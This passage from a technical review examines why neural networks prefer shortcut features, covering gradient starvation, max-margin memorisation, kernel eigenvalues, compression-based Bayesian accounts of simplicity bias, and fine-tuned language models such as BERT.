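The same calculation applies to much larger networks if they are wide enough. In the limit of infinite width, the neural tangent kernel stays constant during training. Lim and colleagues start from a standard result for this limit. With squared loss, the error splits into patterns across the training set, the eigenvectors of the kernel, and each pattern shrinks at its own speed:

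remaining error in pattern *i* = initial error in pattern *i* × exp(−λ_i*t*)

The eigenvalue λ_i takes the place of *a*². In the linear example, the two patterns are the values of *z*_s and *z*_c across the examples, with eigenvalues of 16 and 1.

Correlation between the features widens the gap. If *z*_s and *z*_c have a correlation of 0.6, the eigenvalues become about 16.4 and 0.63, so the fast pattern shrinks 26 times as fast as the slow one instead of 16 times. The fast pattern is then mostly the shortcut plus whatever the core feature shares with it. The slow pattern is roughly the part of the core feature that the shortcut can't predict, which a network needs on conflicting examples.

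The number of examples that share a pattern can raise an eigenvalue, as size does. Lim and colleagues work out the eigenvalues for a linear network whose training data fall into clusters, such as landbirds on land and waterbirds on land. Directions that point towards a cluster have larger eigenvalues if the cluster contains more of the examples or lies further from zero. A network may therefore learn the majority pattern first because it has seen more examples of it, which is an effect of the data rather than of availability.

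To test whether this also holds in nonlinear networks, the researchers split the output of a small image network into components and mapped which pixels affected each one. In digit images with a small patch in the corner, the components with the largest eigenvalues depended on the patch. In Waterbirds, they depended on the background. In CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, they depended on the edges of the face or the background rather than the hair.

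The kernel of a real network changes during training, so eigenvalues measured at the start best describe the early phase. Even a constant kernel would explain only the order in which the network learns features, so a lasting preference for some features needs another cause.

### When one feature uses up the loss

Classifiers usually train on the logarithmic loss rather than squared error. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, define the margin *m* of an example as its label times the network's output, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. The loss on that example is log(1 + exp(−*m*)), and the size of its slope is

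1 / (1 + exp(*m*))

Every weight's gradient from that example contains this factor. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. If the background alone gives a picture a margin of 5, the picture's gradient for the bird weights is only about 1% as large as it was at the start of training.

Suppose both features always agree with the label, and the shortcut has an amplification of 4 and the core feature 1. Each feature's contribution to the margin grows at a rate equal to the square of its amplification times the shared factor, so the contributions stay in a ratio of 16 to 1. When the total margin reaches 5, the core feature has contributed only 0.29. Training on the core feature alone for the same time would have produced a margin of 2.07. The shortcut slows the learning of the core feature by removing most of its gradient.

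Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. In their version, one feature appears in every example of a class and the other in only some. The frequent feature reduces the gradient for the rare one.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They derive each feature's strength from the kernel. They prove that starvation happens when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples, assuming a constant kernel, two classes, and a logarithmic loss with a penalty on large weights. The result concerns the end of training, so it describes a lasting effect.

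In their simplest experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone was enough, and the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training didn't bring back the curved boundary, and neither did several common regularisers, another optimiser or another architecture.

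But the horizontal rule classified every training point correctly, so the training data contained no evidence against it. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ignoring the weaker feature could even help if the dominant feature is as reliable in the test data as in training, since the weaker one might only cause overfitting. Hermann and colleagues add that "strength" combines predictivity with availability, so the theorem doesn't show that availability can outweigh predictivity.

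Starvation is also much weaker when the features sometimes disagree. On a picture that the network gets wrong, with a margin of −3, the factor is 0.95, about 20 times its value at a margin of 3. If the background has a predictivity of 95%, there are 19 matching pictures for each exception. Once the background's contribution to the margin reaches about 2.9, the exceptions together push as hard as all the matching pictures.

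For a linear model that can't classify every example correctly, this pressure is eventually enough. The logarithmic loss then has a single best set of weights (as long as no input duplicates others), and gradient descent eventually reaches it. A model can therefore keep preferring the shortcut only if it has some other way to get the exceptions right.

### Memorising can be cheaper than using the core feature

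A network can fit its training data by relying on a shortcut and memorising the exceptions. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why gradient descent may favour this solution even when a core feature predicts the label perfectly.

The explanation builds on a known result about linear models. If some set of weights classifies every example correctly, scaling those weights up always lowers the logarithmic loss further. The weights therefore keep growing during training, but their proportions approach those of the max-margin solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

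A small calculation shows how this can favour a shortcut. Suppose the core input is always correct and has size 1. The background has size 10 but is wrong on ten training pictures. Each of those pictures also contains a mark of size 10 that appears in no other picture.

A model that used only the core feature would need a weight of 1, so its sum of squared weights would be 1. Another model could put a weight of 0.1 on the background, which gives every matching picture a margin of 1 and every exception a margin of −1. A weight of 0.2 on each exception's own mark then raises that exception's margin to 1. With ten exceptions, the sum of squared weights is 0.01 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.41, so using the background and memorising the exceptions gives a smaller sum than using the core feature.

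The solution with the smallest weight norm uses both features, with the background contributing about 0.71 to the margin and the core feature 0.29. All the training pictures have a margin of 1, but a new exception, without a mark that the model learned in training, has a margin of −0.42, so the model misclassifies it.

The result depends on the number of exceptions. With 25, memorising them becomes hard enough that the core feature contributes more than the background. The preference for the shortcut is lasting, but a larger training set with the same proportions would contain more exceptions, so it could change which feature the model relies on.

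Puli and colleagues used random noise instead of the marks in their example. Each input has 300 numbers. The first is the shortcut, which has a size of 10 and agrees with the label 90% of the time. The second is the label itself, with a size of 1, and the other 298 are noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

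The model classified all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut gave the correct answer and about 30% of the others. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss had fallen to about a billionth but test accuracy was still below chance, so stopping too early can't explain the result.

They also prove that if the shortcut is large enough and there are few exceptions compared with the number of noise inputs, the max-margin solution will, with high probability, rely more on the shortcut than on the core feature. The theorem can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, so having too many weights does not explain this reliance.

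But the argument depends on the loss. Puli and colleagues prove that if all the training examples have exactly the same margin, and there are more examples than weights, a linear model must use the core feature alone. Squared loss reaches zero only when every margin is exactly 1, so the same model trained on squared loss would eventually ignore both the shortcut and the noise. This would take a long time, because the slow pattern's eigenvalue is roughly 280 times smaller than the fast one's.

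Hermann and colleagues trained their networks on squared loss and still found a bias towards available features in the nonlinear ones. Strict max-margin learning therefore can't explain their results, but a related preference for small weights might. When many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, a linear model trained from zero by gradient descent on squared loss converges to the set with the smallest norm. No equally general result exists for deep nonlinear networks.

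### What Hermann and colleagues prove

Hermann and colleagues examine the kernel to find the source of the bias. They compare two infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, one linear and one with ReLU units. To make the mathematics manageable, they assume that the examples in each class hardly vary, and they replace the ReLU network's kernel with a simpler, quadratic one.

They then ask how the function the network learns would change if one feature became slightly larger. They measure the alignment between the original and altered functions, which is 1 if the two have the same shape. The sensitivity to a feature is a derivative of this alignment with respect to the feature's size. They call a network biased towards availability if it is more sensitive to the more amplified feature.

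For the linear network, they prove that the two sensitivities are always equal (Theorem 3). For the ReLU network, the sensitivities differ (Theorem 4), and the direction of the bias is

sign[(*a*_s²μ_s² − *a*_c²μ_c²) × (*a*_s − *a*_c)]

Here μ is the average of a hidden number within its class, and μ is larger for more predictive features. A result of +1 means the network favours the more available feature, and −1 means it favours the less available one. If the two features are equally predictive, the result is +1 whenever their amplifications differ.

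If the shortcut is the more amplified feature, the network leans towards it when *a*_sμ_s is greater than *a*_cμ_c. The formula therefore says how much extra amplification makes up for lower predictivity. With the core feature at 90%, the thresholds are:

| Shortcut's predictivity | μ_s | Relative amplification above which the shortcut wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 1.04 | 1.2 |
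| 80% | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 5.1 |

Hermann and colleagues checked the approximations by fitting kernel models to 50 examples whose values varied slightly. They found the same pattern with the quadratic kernel and the true ReLU kernel.

But the theorem gives only the direction of the bias and does not establish whether it is large enough to matter. The first eight derivatives of the alignment are the same for both features, and only the ninth differs. Under the paper's definitions, even doubling one feature's size lowers the alignment by less than a millionth. The proof shows that ReLU networks are not exactly neutral, but an effect this small can't account for a measured bias of 0.53.

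Theorem 3 is also narrower than it sounds. The function that the linear network learns under these assumptions is proportional to

*a*_s²μ_s*z*_s + *a*_c²μ_c*z*_c

If the shortcut has four times the amplification of the other feature and the two are equally predictive, the network gives the shortcut's hidden number 16 times as much weight as the other feature's. It would therefore follow the shortcut when the two features conflict equally strongly. The sensitivities don't reflect this, because making a feature larger doesn't change the shape of the linear network's function.

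The 16-to-1 ratio is the same as in the earlier example where both features were always right. When examples within a class hardly vary, the two features almost never disagree, so the training data can't correct the ratio. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the hidden numbers did vary, and a linear network had a single best weighting to find. That is a more likely reason than Theorem 3 for the small bias they measured in linear networks.

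### A bias that comes from frequency

Lim and colleagues drop the assumption that examples hardly vary, and find that even fully trained linear networks can favour the majority pattern. They consider clusters of examples whose centres lie in perpendicular directions from zero. If a linear network minimises squared error, the size of its weight in the direction of cluster *k* is

*w*_k = π_k*r*_k / (*V* + π_k*r*_k²)

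where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, *r*_k is the distance of its centre from zero and *V* is the average variance within the clusters.

Suppose there are two common clusters, each with 45% of the examples, and two rare ones, each with 5%. In Waterbirds terms, the common clusters would be the pictures where bird and background match. If all the centres are at a distance of 1, the weights are:

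| Variance within clusters | Weight for a common cluster | Weight for a rare cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

With no variance, the network can fit every cluster exactly, so their frequencies don't matter. With more variance, a large weight on a rare cluster's direction adds noise to the output for every example but helps with only a few.

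This doesn't contradict Theorem 3, which assumes almost no variance and concerns a feature's size rather than its frequency. The effect that Lim and colleagues describe disappears in the limit that Hermann and colleagues study. Lim and colleagues also trained a small ReLU network on four clusters in a plane. Its boundary tilted towards the common clusters when the variance was large, but changing the frequencies made no difference when the variance was tiny.

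They conclude that max-margin learning is not the only cause of shortcut learning. They support this by analysing a penalty on large outputs, one method for stopping margins from growing. As the penalty becomes very strong, a linear network trained on the logarithmic loss ends up with the same relative weights as one trained on squared loss, so it still favours the common clusters.

Puli and colleagues found that equal margins remove the shortcut, but their core feature contained no noise, so equal margins were possible. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, every direction is noisy, and no linear network can give all the examples the same margin.

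The cluster frequencies in the training data justify a low weight on the rare clusters. With a variance of 0.5, the network in the table would be right on about 84% of new examples from the common clusters and 57% from the rare ones, or 81% overall. Equal weights would give 76% in every cluster. The network is therefore relying on support rather than salience in this case.

The perpendicular centres also differ from most shortcuts in that the rare clusters share nothing with the common ones, and the network stays slightly above chance on the rare clusters. With a more typical shortcut, such as the background in bird pictures, the network does worse than chance on landbirds on water because they share their background with waterbirds on water.

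### When the shortcut stops producing gradients

Gradient starvation predicts that a well-learned shortcut hinders learning of the core feature. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that such a shortcut can also help the network learn that feature. They trained small transformers on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The correct label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. Each training set contained 16,384 lists, and the shortcut gave the right label on 50%, 70% or 90% of them.

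The test set had 2,048 lists, and the shortcut was wrong on all of them. A training run counted as a success if the network got every list right at any of the regular checks during 15,000 passes through the data.

| Shortcut right in training | Successes, one layer and one head | Successes, two layers and two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

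The smaller network got stuck on the shortcut, as expected. The larger one learned the correct rule most often when the shortcut was most predictive. At first it followed the shortcut and got nearly all the conflicting lists wrong. After a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes, its accuracy on those lists rose, usually with little loss on the others. This happened even though only about 1,600 training lists contradicted the shortcut.

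Chou and Hoang propose an explanation they call shortcut saturation. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the lists that fit it have almost no loss left and produce very small gradients, while the exceptions still produce large ones. At 90%, the gradient from the exceptions ended up about 9 times as large as the gradient from the lists that fit the shortcut in the smaller network, and 17 times as large in the larger one.

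But a stronger gradient from the exceptions can't be the whole explanation. If these gradients are averages within each group, a network whose weights had stopped changing would also show a ratio of 9, with nine ordinary lists balancing each exception. The smaller network's ratios were 1.0, 2.4 and 8.8 in the three conditions, close to the 1, 2.3 and 9 that such a balance predicts. Its two gradients also pointed in almost exactly opposite directions at 70% and 90%, so the ordinary lists together cancelled the stronger gradient from the exceptions.

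In the larger network's successful runs at 90%, the two gradients were close to perpendicular by the end, so the network could improve on the exceptions without getting worse on the rest. Chou and Hoang suggest that the second layer makes this possible by leaving room for the correct rule alongside the shortcut, but they describe their evidence as correlational.

With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 larger networks succeeded at some point in the 90% condition, but 15 of them later fell back to the shortcut. In a harder task, where the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, a one-layer network did better than any of the two-layer ones. Two-layer networks benefited from an informative shortcut on all four main tasks, but adding the second layer did not help on every one.

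Puli and colleagues' linear model also received large gradients from its exceptions, but those gradients led it to memorise noise. Large gradients from exceptions therefore help only if the network can learn the core rule more easily than it can memorise the exceptions. Nobody has shown how to predict which will be easier for a large network trained on photographs or text.

### Sudden switches

Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, found late changes of strategy in an even simpler model. They first tested 99 people, who pressed one of two keys in response to a cloud of moving coloured dots. Initially, only the direction of motion indicated the right key, and on many trials it was hard to see. Partway through, the colour began to indicate the right key as well, but the participants were not told.

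About half of the people (49) suddenly improved on the trials where the motion was hardest to see. Löwe and colleagues then trained 99 networks, each matched to one person's accuracy on the motion task. Of these, 46 improved just as suddenly. The improvement came on average 175 trials after the colour became useful, compared with 130 for people. The networks learned by ordinary gradient descent with a constant learning rate and some added noise, so the sudden change did not require a separate mechanism.

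Each network had one input for motion and one for colour. It multiplied each input by a weight and also by a "gate", and a penalty pushed the gates towards zero. While the colour was useless, its gate stayed near zero. During training, the gate and the weight each change at a rate proportional to the other's size, so a gate near zero also makes the weight change slowly.

In the published settings, the colour input has a typical size of 0.22 and the penalty is 0.07. If the network is undecided, its error is 1, and the gate can grow only if the colour weight is above roughly 0.07/0.22, or 0.32. If the network already gets the right answer from motion, the error is smaller, so the colour weight must be larger for the gate to grow. This effect is a form of gradient starvation.

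The added noise can carry the weight over this threshold. Its standard deviation is 0.05 per trial, so noise alone would typically move a weight by about 0.5 in 100 trials. Some networks will therefore cross the threshold early, some late and some not at all. Löwe and colleagues call what the weight has learned while the gate is closed "silent knowledge". Without the penalty, or with a penalty on squared gate sizes, the networks didn't show the same delays or the split between those that switched and those that didn't.

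In a network with a hidden layer, only 18.2% of runs showed a sudden switch. The task also differs from most shortcut experiments. The networks ignored the colour at first because it was useless, and it was an easy feature once it became useful. The result is therefore weak evidence that networks will eventually give up an available shortcut for a harder rule. But it does show that behaviour can stay the same for a long time while the weights are changing, so a conflict test during that period would miss an upcoming switch.

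## Whether salience is a Bayesian prior under another name

Gradient descent learns some features late and others barely at all, and it can make memorising exceptions easier than using the core feature. A defender of the Bayesian view could accept this and reply that these effects are how a network comes to have a prior. Every learner needs a prior, and a network's favours features that are easy to extract. On this account, a network relies on the background in bird pictures because it hasn't yet seen enough evidence to overcome that prior, and with more evidence it would switch to the bird. Frank's remark that "specificity or salience" is an ill-posed question fits this view.

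The reply that salience is a Bayesian prior would be empty if any preference could count as a prior. It needs a way to measure the prior in advance and predict how many examples will overturn it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) propose such a method in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*.

### Counting in bits

They treat learning as compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of a training set when they already have the pictures. The sender first describes a rule and then uses it to encode the labels. A label to which the rule gives a probability of *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a label with a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15. This is a two-part code, and the minimum description length principle recommends the rule with the smallest total. Averaged over training sets of *N* examples, and leaving out a constant that is the same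 for every rule, the total is

description length = bits for the rule + *N* × excess bits per label

The excess is how many more bits per label the rule needs than the best possible predictor. For example, if a core feature is always right, a shortcut that is right 95% of the time has an excess of about 0.29 bits.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.30 bits per label, while the core feature takes 500 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.10 bits per label.

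| Training examples | Shortcut | Core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 bits | 550 bits |
| 2,000 | 700 bits | 700 bits |
| 10,000 | 3,100 bits | 1,500 bits |

The core feature takes 400 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.20 bits on every label, so the two total description lengths are equal at 400/0.20 = 2,000 examples. A learner that minimises description length would use the shortcut below that number and the core feature above it.

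This is Bayes' rule in different units. The most efficient code gives a rule with prior probability *P* a description of about −log₂ *P* bits, and taking logarithms of Bayes' rule gives

−log₂ posterior = −log₂ prior − log₂ likelihood + constant

The rule with the shortest total description therefore also has the highest posterior. A difference of 400 bits makes the shortcut 2^400 times as probable as the core feature under the prior. Each label multiplies the odds in favour of the core feature by about 1.15 on average, so 2,000 labels are enough to cancel the shortcut's lead.

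A complicated rule can take more bits to specify even if the learner has no prior preference for simple rules. A rule that assigns each of 100 symbols to one of two groups has 2^100 versions, so a learner that assigns them all equal probability still needs 100 bits to pick out the right one. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) makes a related point about comparing whole models. Bayesian comparison automatically favours the simpler model, so the prior doesn't need to include that preference.

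### Estimating what a feature costs

The shortest possible description of a rule is its Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Marty and colleagues use a substitute called prequential coding. They train a network on the first few examples, record its loss on the next ones, retrain it on the larger set, and so on. The description length is the total loss beyond what the final network would have had on the same labels:

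bits for the rule ≈ Σ (loss on label *i* after training on the earlier examples − final network's loss on label *i*)

If a network needs 1 bit more per label than its final version for the first 60 labels, half a bit more for the next 80 and nothing extra after that, learning the rule takes 60 + 40 = 100 extra bits. The total is low when the network learns the rule from few examples, and the number of training steps doesn't enter the formula. The total for one feature is measured by shuffling all the others so that only this one can predict the label.

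### Coloured digits and watermarks

They tested the theory on a small network that classified pictures of handwritten digits by whether the digit was 5 or higher. They coloured each digit red or green.

In Scenario A, the digit always gave the right label and the colour gave it 75% of the time. An ideal rule based on colour would therefore have an excess of 0.81 bits per label over a rule based on the digit. The theory predicts that the network will use the colour when it has few examples and the digit when it has many. If the colour were right 90% of the time, the excess would fall to 0.47 bits and the network would need about 1.7 times as many examples to switch.

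Scenario B, by contrast, made the digit less reliable by flipping 15% of the labels. The colour alone was now useless, because red indicated a high label in half of the pictures and a low one in the other half. Each picture also had a watermark in its last column of pixels, drawn from one of two banks of 50 random patterns. The bank indicated which meaning the colour had in that picture. A network that learned all 100 patterns could combine watermark and colour to get every label right, while one that relied on the digit could get only 85% right.

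Marty and colleagues shuffled one feature at a time across the test pictures and measured the drop in accuracy to see which feature a network was using. In both scenarios the network changed features at about the predicted number of examples. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the change was gradual, presumably because a network can use a little of both features for a while. The researchers then varied the reliability of the colour and the digit, and the number of watermarks. Across all these settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

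Scenario B is good evidence for the Bayesian side, because with enough examples the network switched from an easy feature to a much more laborious rule that the data supported better. But the experiments used one type of small network and simple images, partly because prequential coding requires so much retraining. A high correlation is also easier to get when the switching points range widely.

A simpler theory, that a network uses the digit as soon as it can, might also do nearly as well. Suppose a network guesses until it has seen 1,000 examples and then suddenly masters the digit. The simpler theory would predict that it starts using the digit at 1,000 examples, while in Scenario A the description lengths would cross at about 1,230. Marty and colleagues compare their predictions with the networks' behaviour but not with this alternative.

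### Do trained networks sample from a posterior?

Another line of work defines the prior without any training. Researchers set a network's weights at random many times and record which function it computes each time. A function's prior probability is the share of random settings that produce it. Its posterior probability is its share of the settings that get every training example right.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) proposed that this posterior approximates what training finds. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a training method that computes each step from a small random batch of examples. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They trained a network a million times, from different starting weights, to tell odd from even digits in 10,000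 pictures. Each time, they recorded its answers on the same 100 test pictures, for which there are about 10^30 possible sets of answers. Random settings almost never fit 10,000 pictures, so they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a mathematical stand-in for a very wide network with random weights.

The two methods agreed closely. They had 913 sets of answers in common, which made up 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior. Other optimisers gave similar results, as did training for 64 more passes after the network had fitted all the training pictures.

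But the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so this was not a conflict test and doesn't show how a network chooses between an easy feature and a better-supported one.

The agreement also broke down when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The sets of answers that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the posterior, but only 24.3% of the SGD training runs. The trained networks got 13.4% of the test pictures wrong, compared with 5.8% for the Bayesian estimate. Randomising a fifth of the labels makes about a tenth of them wrong, so the network has to fit a good rule and many exceptions, much as it does with a 90% shortcut. The dispute matters most in cases like this.

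Theory gives little reason to expect an exact match. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would sample from a posterior in the special case where the noise in its steps is equally strong in every direction and stays constant during training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) finds that SGD with a constant step size and appropriately chosen parameters can approximate Bayesian inference.

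Experiments comparing random and trained networks have given mixed results. According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Chiang and colleagues found in 2023 that networks still generalise when their weights come from gradient-free methods, including random sampling. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) compared random and trained networks that fitted all of a small training set. Wider networks generalised better, but only because of SGD. Greater depth harmed generalisation about equally in random and trained networks, so that effect came from the architecture. A prior taken from random weights would therefore miss part of what training does.

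### Changing the prior

A correlation between random and trained networks could have some other cause. A better test is to change the prior and see whether the trained networks change with it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, did this with functions that give a yes or no answer for each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. Earlier work had found that the prior probability of such a function has an upper limit that falls exponentially with its complexity:

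*P*(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

Here *K*(*f*) measures how poorly the function's 128 answers compress, and *a* and *b* are constants. Each extra bit of complexity therefore lowers the limit by a constant factor. The two-part code assumes this same link between bits and log prior.

The researchers weakened this preference for simple functions by drawing the starting weights of a tanh network from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the rest. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the weaker preference did much worse, although both kinds fitted the training data perfectly. Even the weaker prior made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average one, but the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the complex ones together were still more probable.

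They also multiplied the prior by the probability that a function of a given complexity would fit the training data. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that SGD found.

This is the best evidence that something like a prior shapes what networks learn. But a function can be simple in this sense without being easy to notice in a picture. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that their methods probably can't explain how learning new features improves generalisation, and that SGD may add other biases. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) separates two further meanings of simplicity, which are using simple features and sitting in a flat region where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The flat region gives the network a short description in the Bayesian sense, but whether it also leads to simple features is a separate question.

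### What the model cost measures

Prequential coding measures how many examples a network needs to learn a feature, which is also one way to measure availability. So the "prior" in the coloured-digit experiments is largely salience expressed in bits.

How we measure a rule's complexity can decide whether a network looks rational. Shah and colleagues' networks kept using an easy number that was right 95% of the time, although a rule with seven bands fit the labels better by about 4,000 bits. Writing such a rule as a formula means naming the number and giving six cut-offs to one part in a thousand, which takes well under 100 bits, so a prior based on formula length couldn't justify the networks' choice. But if a network had to guess the first 5,000 labels before it found a banded rule, the rule would take about 5,000 bits under prequential coding, and the easy number would be the correct choice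 for that network.

A rule's measured description length also depends on the training procedure. Paren's Transformer learned a parity rule from 80,000 examples only after extra training, so the description length of that rule would depend on the number of training steps.

The theory isn't circular, because Marty and colleagues measure each feature separately and then predict what happens when the features compete. Endress's account of salience needs the same kind of test. The Bayesian description also specifies how much extra support will make up for a given difference in salience, but it doesn't explain why the network needs far more examples for one feature than for another.

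If the preference is a prior, we can ask whether it is a good one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends the opposite prior for hard problems such as vision, because a very simple solution that appears to work on a problem engineers have struggled with for decades is probably a shortcut.

### Rescaling an input

Multiplying one of a network's inputs by 64 changes neither the possible rules nor the evidence for each. A learner with a prior over the rules themselves, such as "birds are more likely than backgrounds to decide the label", would reach the same conclusion as before. But Hermann and colleagues found that nonlinear networks relied more on a feature after this kind of scaling, even when another feature was equally predictive.

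A Bayesian could reply that the prior concerns the weights. In the earlier linear example, the shortcut needed a coefficient of 0.6. Amplifying the shortcut feature by 4 reduces the required weight to 0.15, which is more probable than 0.6 under a prior that favours small weights. The rescaling has therefore changed the prior over rules. This reply is consistent, but such a prior depends on the data's units and no longer expresses how plausible a rule is.

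One could test this reply by multiplying the starting weights on an input by 4 instead of the input itself. Before training, both changes have the same effect on the output, so they give the same prior over functions, in the sense Mingard's group uses. But in the linear example, multiplying the input by 4 makes gradient descent change the coefficient 16 times as fast, while multiplying the starting weight by 4 doesn't affect the speed. If networks came to rely on the feature equally in both cases, the prior would be the better explanation. If only the larger input had an effect, learning speed would be. Hermann and colleagues amplified the input, which changes both the prior and the learning speed.

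### More examples or more training

The explanations also differ in what should make a network give up a shortcut. More examples should overcome a prior, and longer training should overcome slow learning, but both may fail if the shortcut has starved the other feature of gradient.

| Why the network prefers the easy feature | More distinct examples, same number of steps | Longer training on the same examples | Evidence |
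|---|---|---|---|
| A prior over rules | Overturn the preference at a predictable point | No effect once the network has settled | Marty and colleagues predicted the switching points well, but larger training sets also meant more steps |
| A preference for small weights | Overturn it when there are too many exceptions to memorise cheaply | No effect | Puli and colleagues' linear model was still below chance on conflicting data after 50,000 passes |
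| Slower learning of the harder feature | Little or no effect | Removes the preference | Paren's Transformer needed ten times as many steps; 23 of Chou and Hoang's 30 larger networks learned the correct rule with a 90% shortcut, often very late |
| Starvation by a feature that is always right | No effect while the two features agree | No effect | Longer training did not restore the curved boundary in Pezeshki and colleagues' crescents |

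A preference for small weights leads to the same two predictions as a prior, so memorising exceptions is the part of the mechanism that best fits the Bayesian description. Starvation also fits when two features agree on every example, because the labels then give a Bayesian no reason to switch features. It is harder to reconcile with that description when the starved feature predicts the label better. Shah and colleagues' banded numbers may be an example, but they didn't vary training length and the number of examples separately.

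Marty and colleagues didn't either. They stopped training after three consecutive passes through the data with too little improvement. At 64 examples per step, three passes take 48 steps with 1,000 examples and about 4,700 steps with 100,000. A feature that is slow to show progress would therefore have had far fewer steps to do so in the smaller training sets. The same stopping rule presumably applied when they measured each feature's cost, so their predictions could be accurate whether the delay came from a lack of evidence or a lack of steps.

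Chou and Hoang's experiment with lists of numbers is harder to reconcile with a prior. All of their training sets had 16,384 lists. When the shortcut was right half the time, it was useless, and a network that missed the correct rule needed 1 bit to encode each label, or 16,384 bits in all. When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, a network that used it needed only about 7,700 bits. The evidence for the correct rule was therefore more than twice as strong when the shortcut was useless. The smaller networks did better in that case, as the evidence would suggest, but the larger ones never succeeded in it and usually did when the shortcut was right 90% of the time.

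It seems plausible that the larger networks failed to *find* the correct rule, and that their prior didn't count against it. If so, however, the path of gradient descent decided the outcome. Varying the number of examples and the number of training steps independently, on data where the harder feature is more predictive, would show how common this is.

### Patterns that occur often

Networks may have no special preference for simple features. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evidence that networks learn statistics in a characteristic order. Image networks first learn differences between the average pictures of each class, and only later how several pixels vary together. Language models first match the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. They suggest that networks may instead be biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often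 in the training data, and that many of these patterns are simple because of nature or the way people collect data.

They offer this as a possibility and don't test it. If it were true, it would favour the view that networks learn the best-supported regularity, because the number of examples is one kind of support. Frequency does have some effect. In Lim and colleagues' calculations, linear networks gave more weight to common clusters of examples than to rare ones.

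But repetition across examples can't be the only cause. Hermann and colleagues' two hidden numbers were both present in every example, and the network preferred the amplified one even when they were equally predictive. Each of Shah and colleagues' joined pictures contained both a digit and a photograph. Extending the idea to repetition within a picture would cover a larger circle, which repeats its colour over more pixels, and would fit Hermann and colleagues' view that copying a feature is a form of amplification. It wouldn't cover multiplying a number by 64, which doesn't repeat anything.

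Frequency complicates the watermark experiment. Marty and colleagues made the watermarks more complex by adding patterns to the banks, and expected larger banks to delay the switch away from the digit. But larger banks also make each pattern rarer. In a training set of 10,000 pictures, each pattern appears about 1,000 times if there are five in each bank, but only about 100 times if there are 50. A delay could therefore occur because the network has more patterns to learn or because it sees each one less often.

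## Language models: what pretraining makes salient

Most of the networks described so far started training from random weights. Developers usually apply a language model to a new task after pretraining it to predict words in a very large amount of text. They can then fine-tune it, which means continuing gradient descent on examples of the new task, or they can put a few examples in the prompt without changing the weights. In both cases, pretraining has already made some features easy to extract and left others hard. The features that are salient to a language model therefore depend partly on its pretraining text, much as the dog-and-cat network relied less on colour if it had first been trained on ImageNet.

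### Counterexamples and extractability

BERT, which Google released in 2018, sometimes ignored features it could evidently extract. After researchers fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence implies another, it treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. Of the training pairs with this kind of overlap, 90% were labeled "entailment" and 10% were not. Yet a probe could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with more than 90% accuracy.

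Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that such choices can be predicted from how extractable each feature is after pretraining and how many fine-tuning examples tell the features apart. In their experiments, the core feature always determined the label. At first, every training example had either both features or neither, so the shortcut predicted the label equally well. The researchers then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the examples with ones that had only the shortcut feature, for which the shortcut predicted the wrong label. They measured extractability by prequential coding, as Marty and colleagues later did, and compared the number of bits needed to learn each feature.

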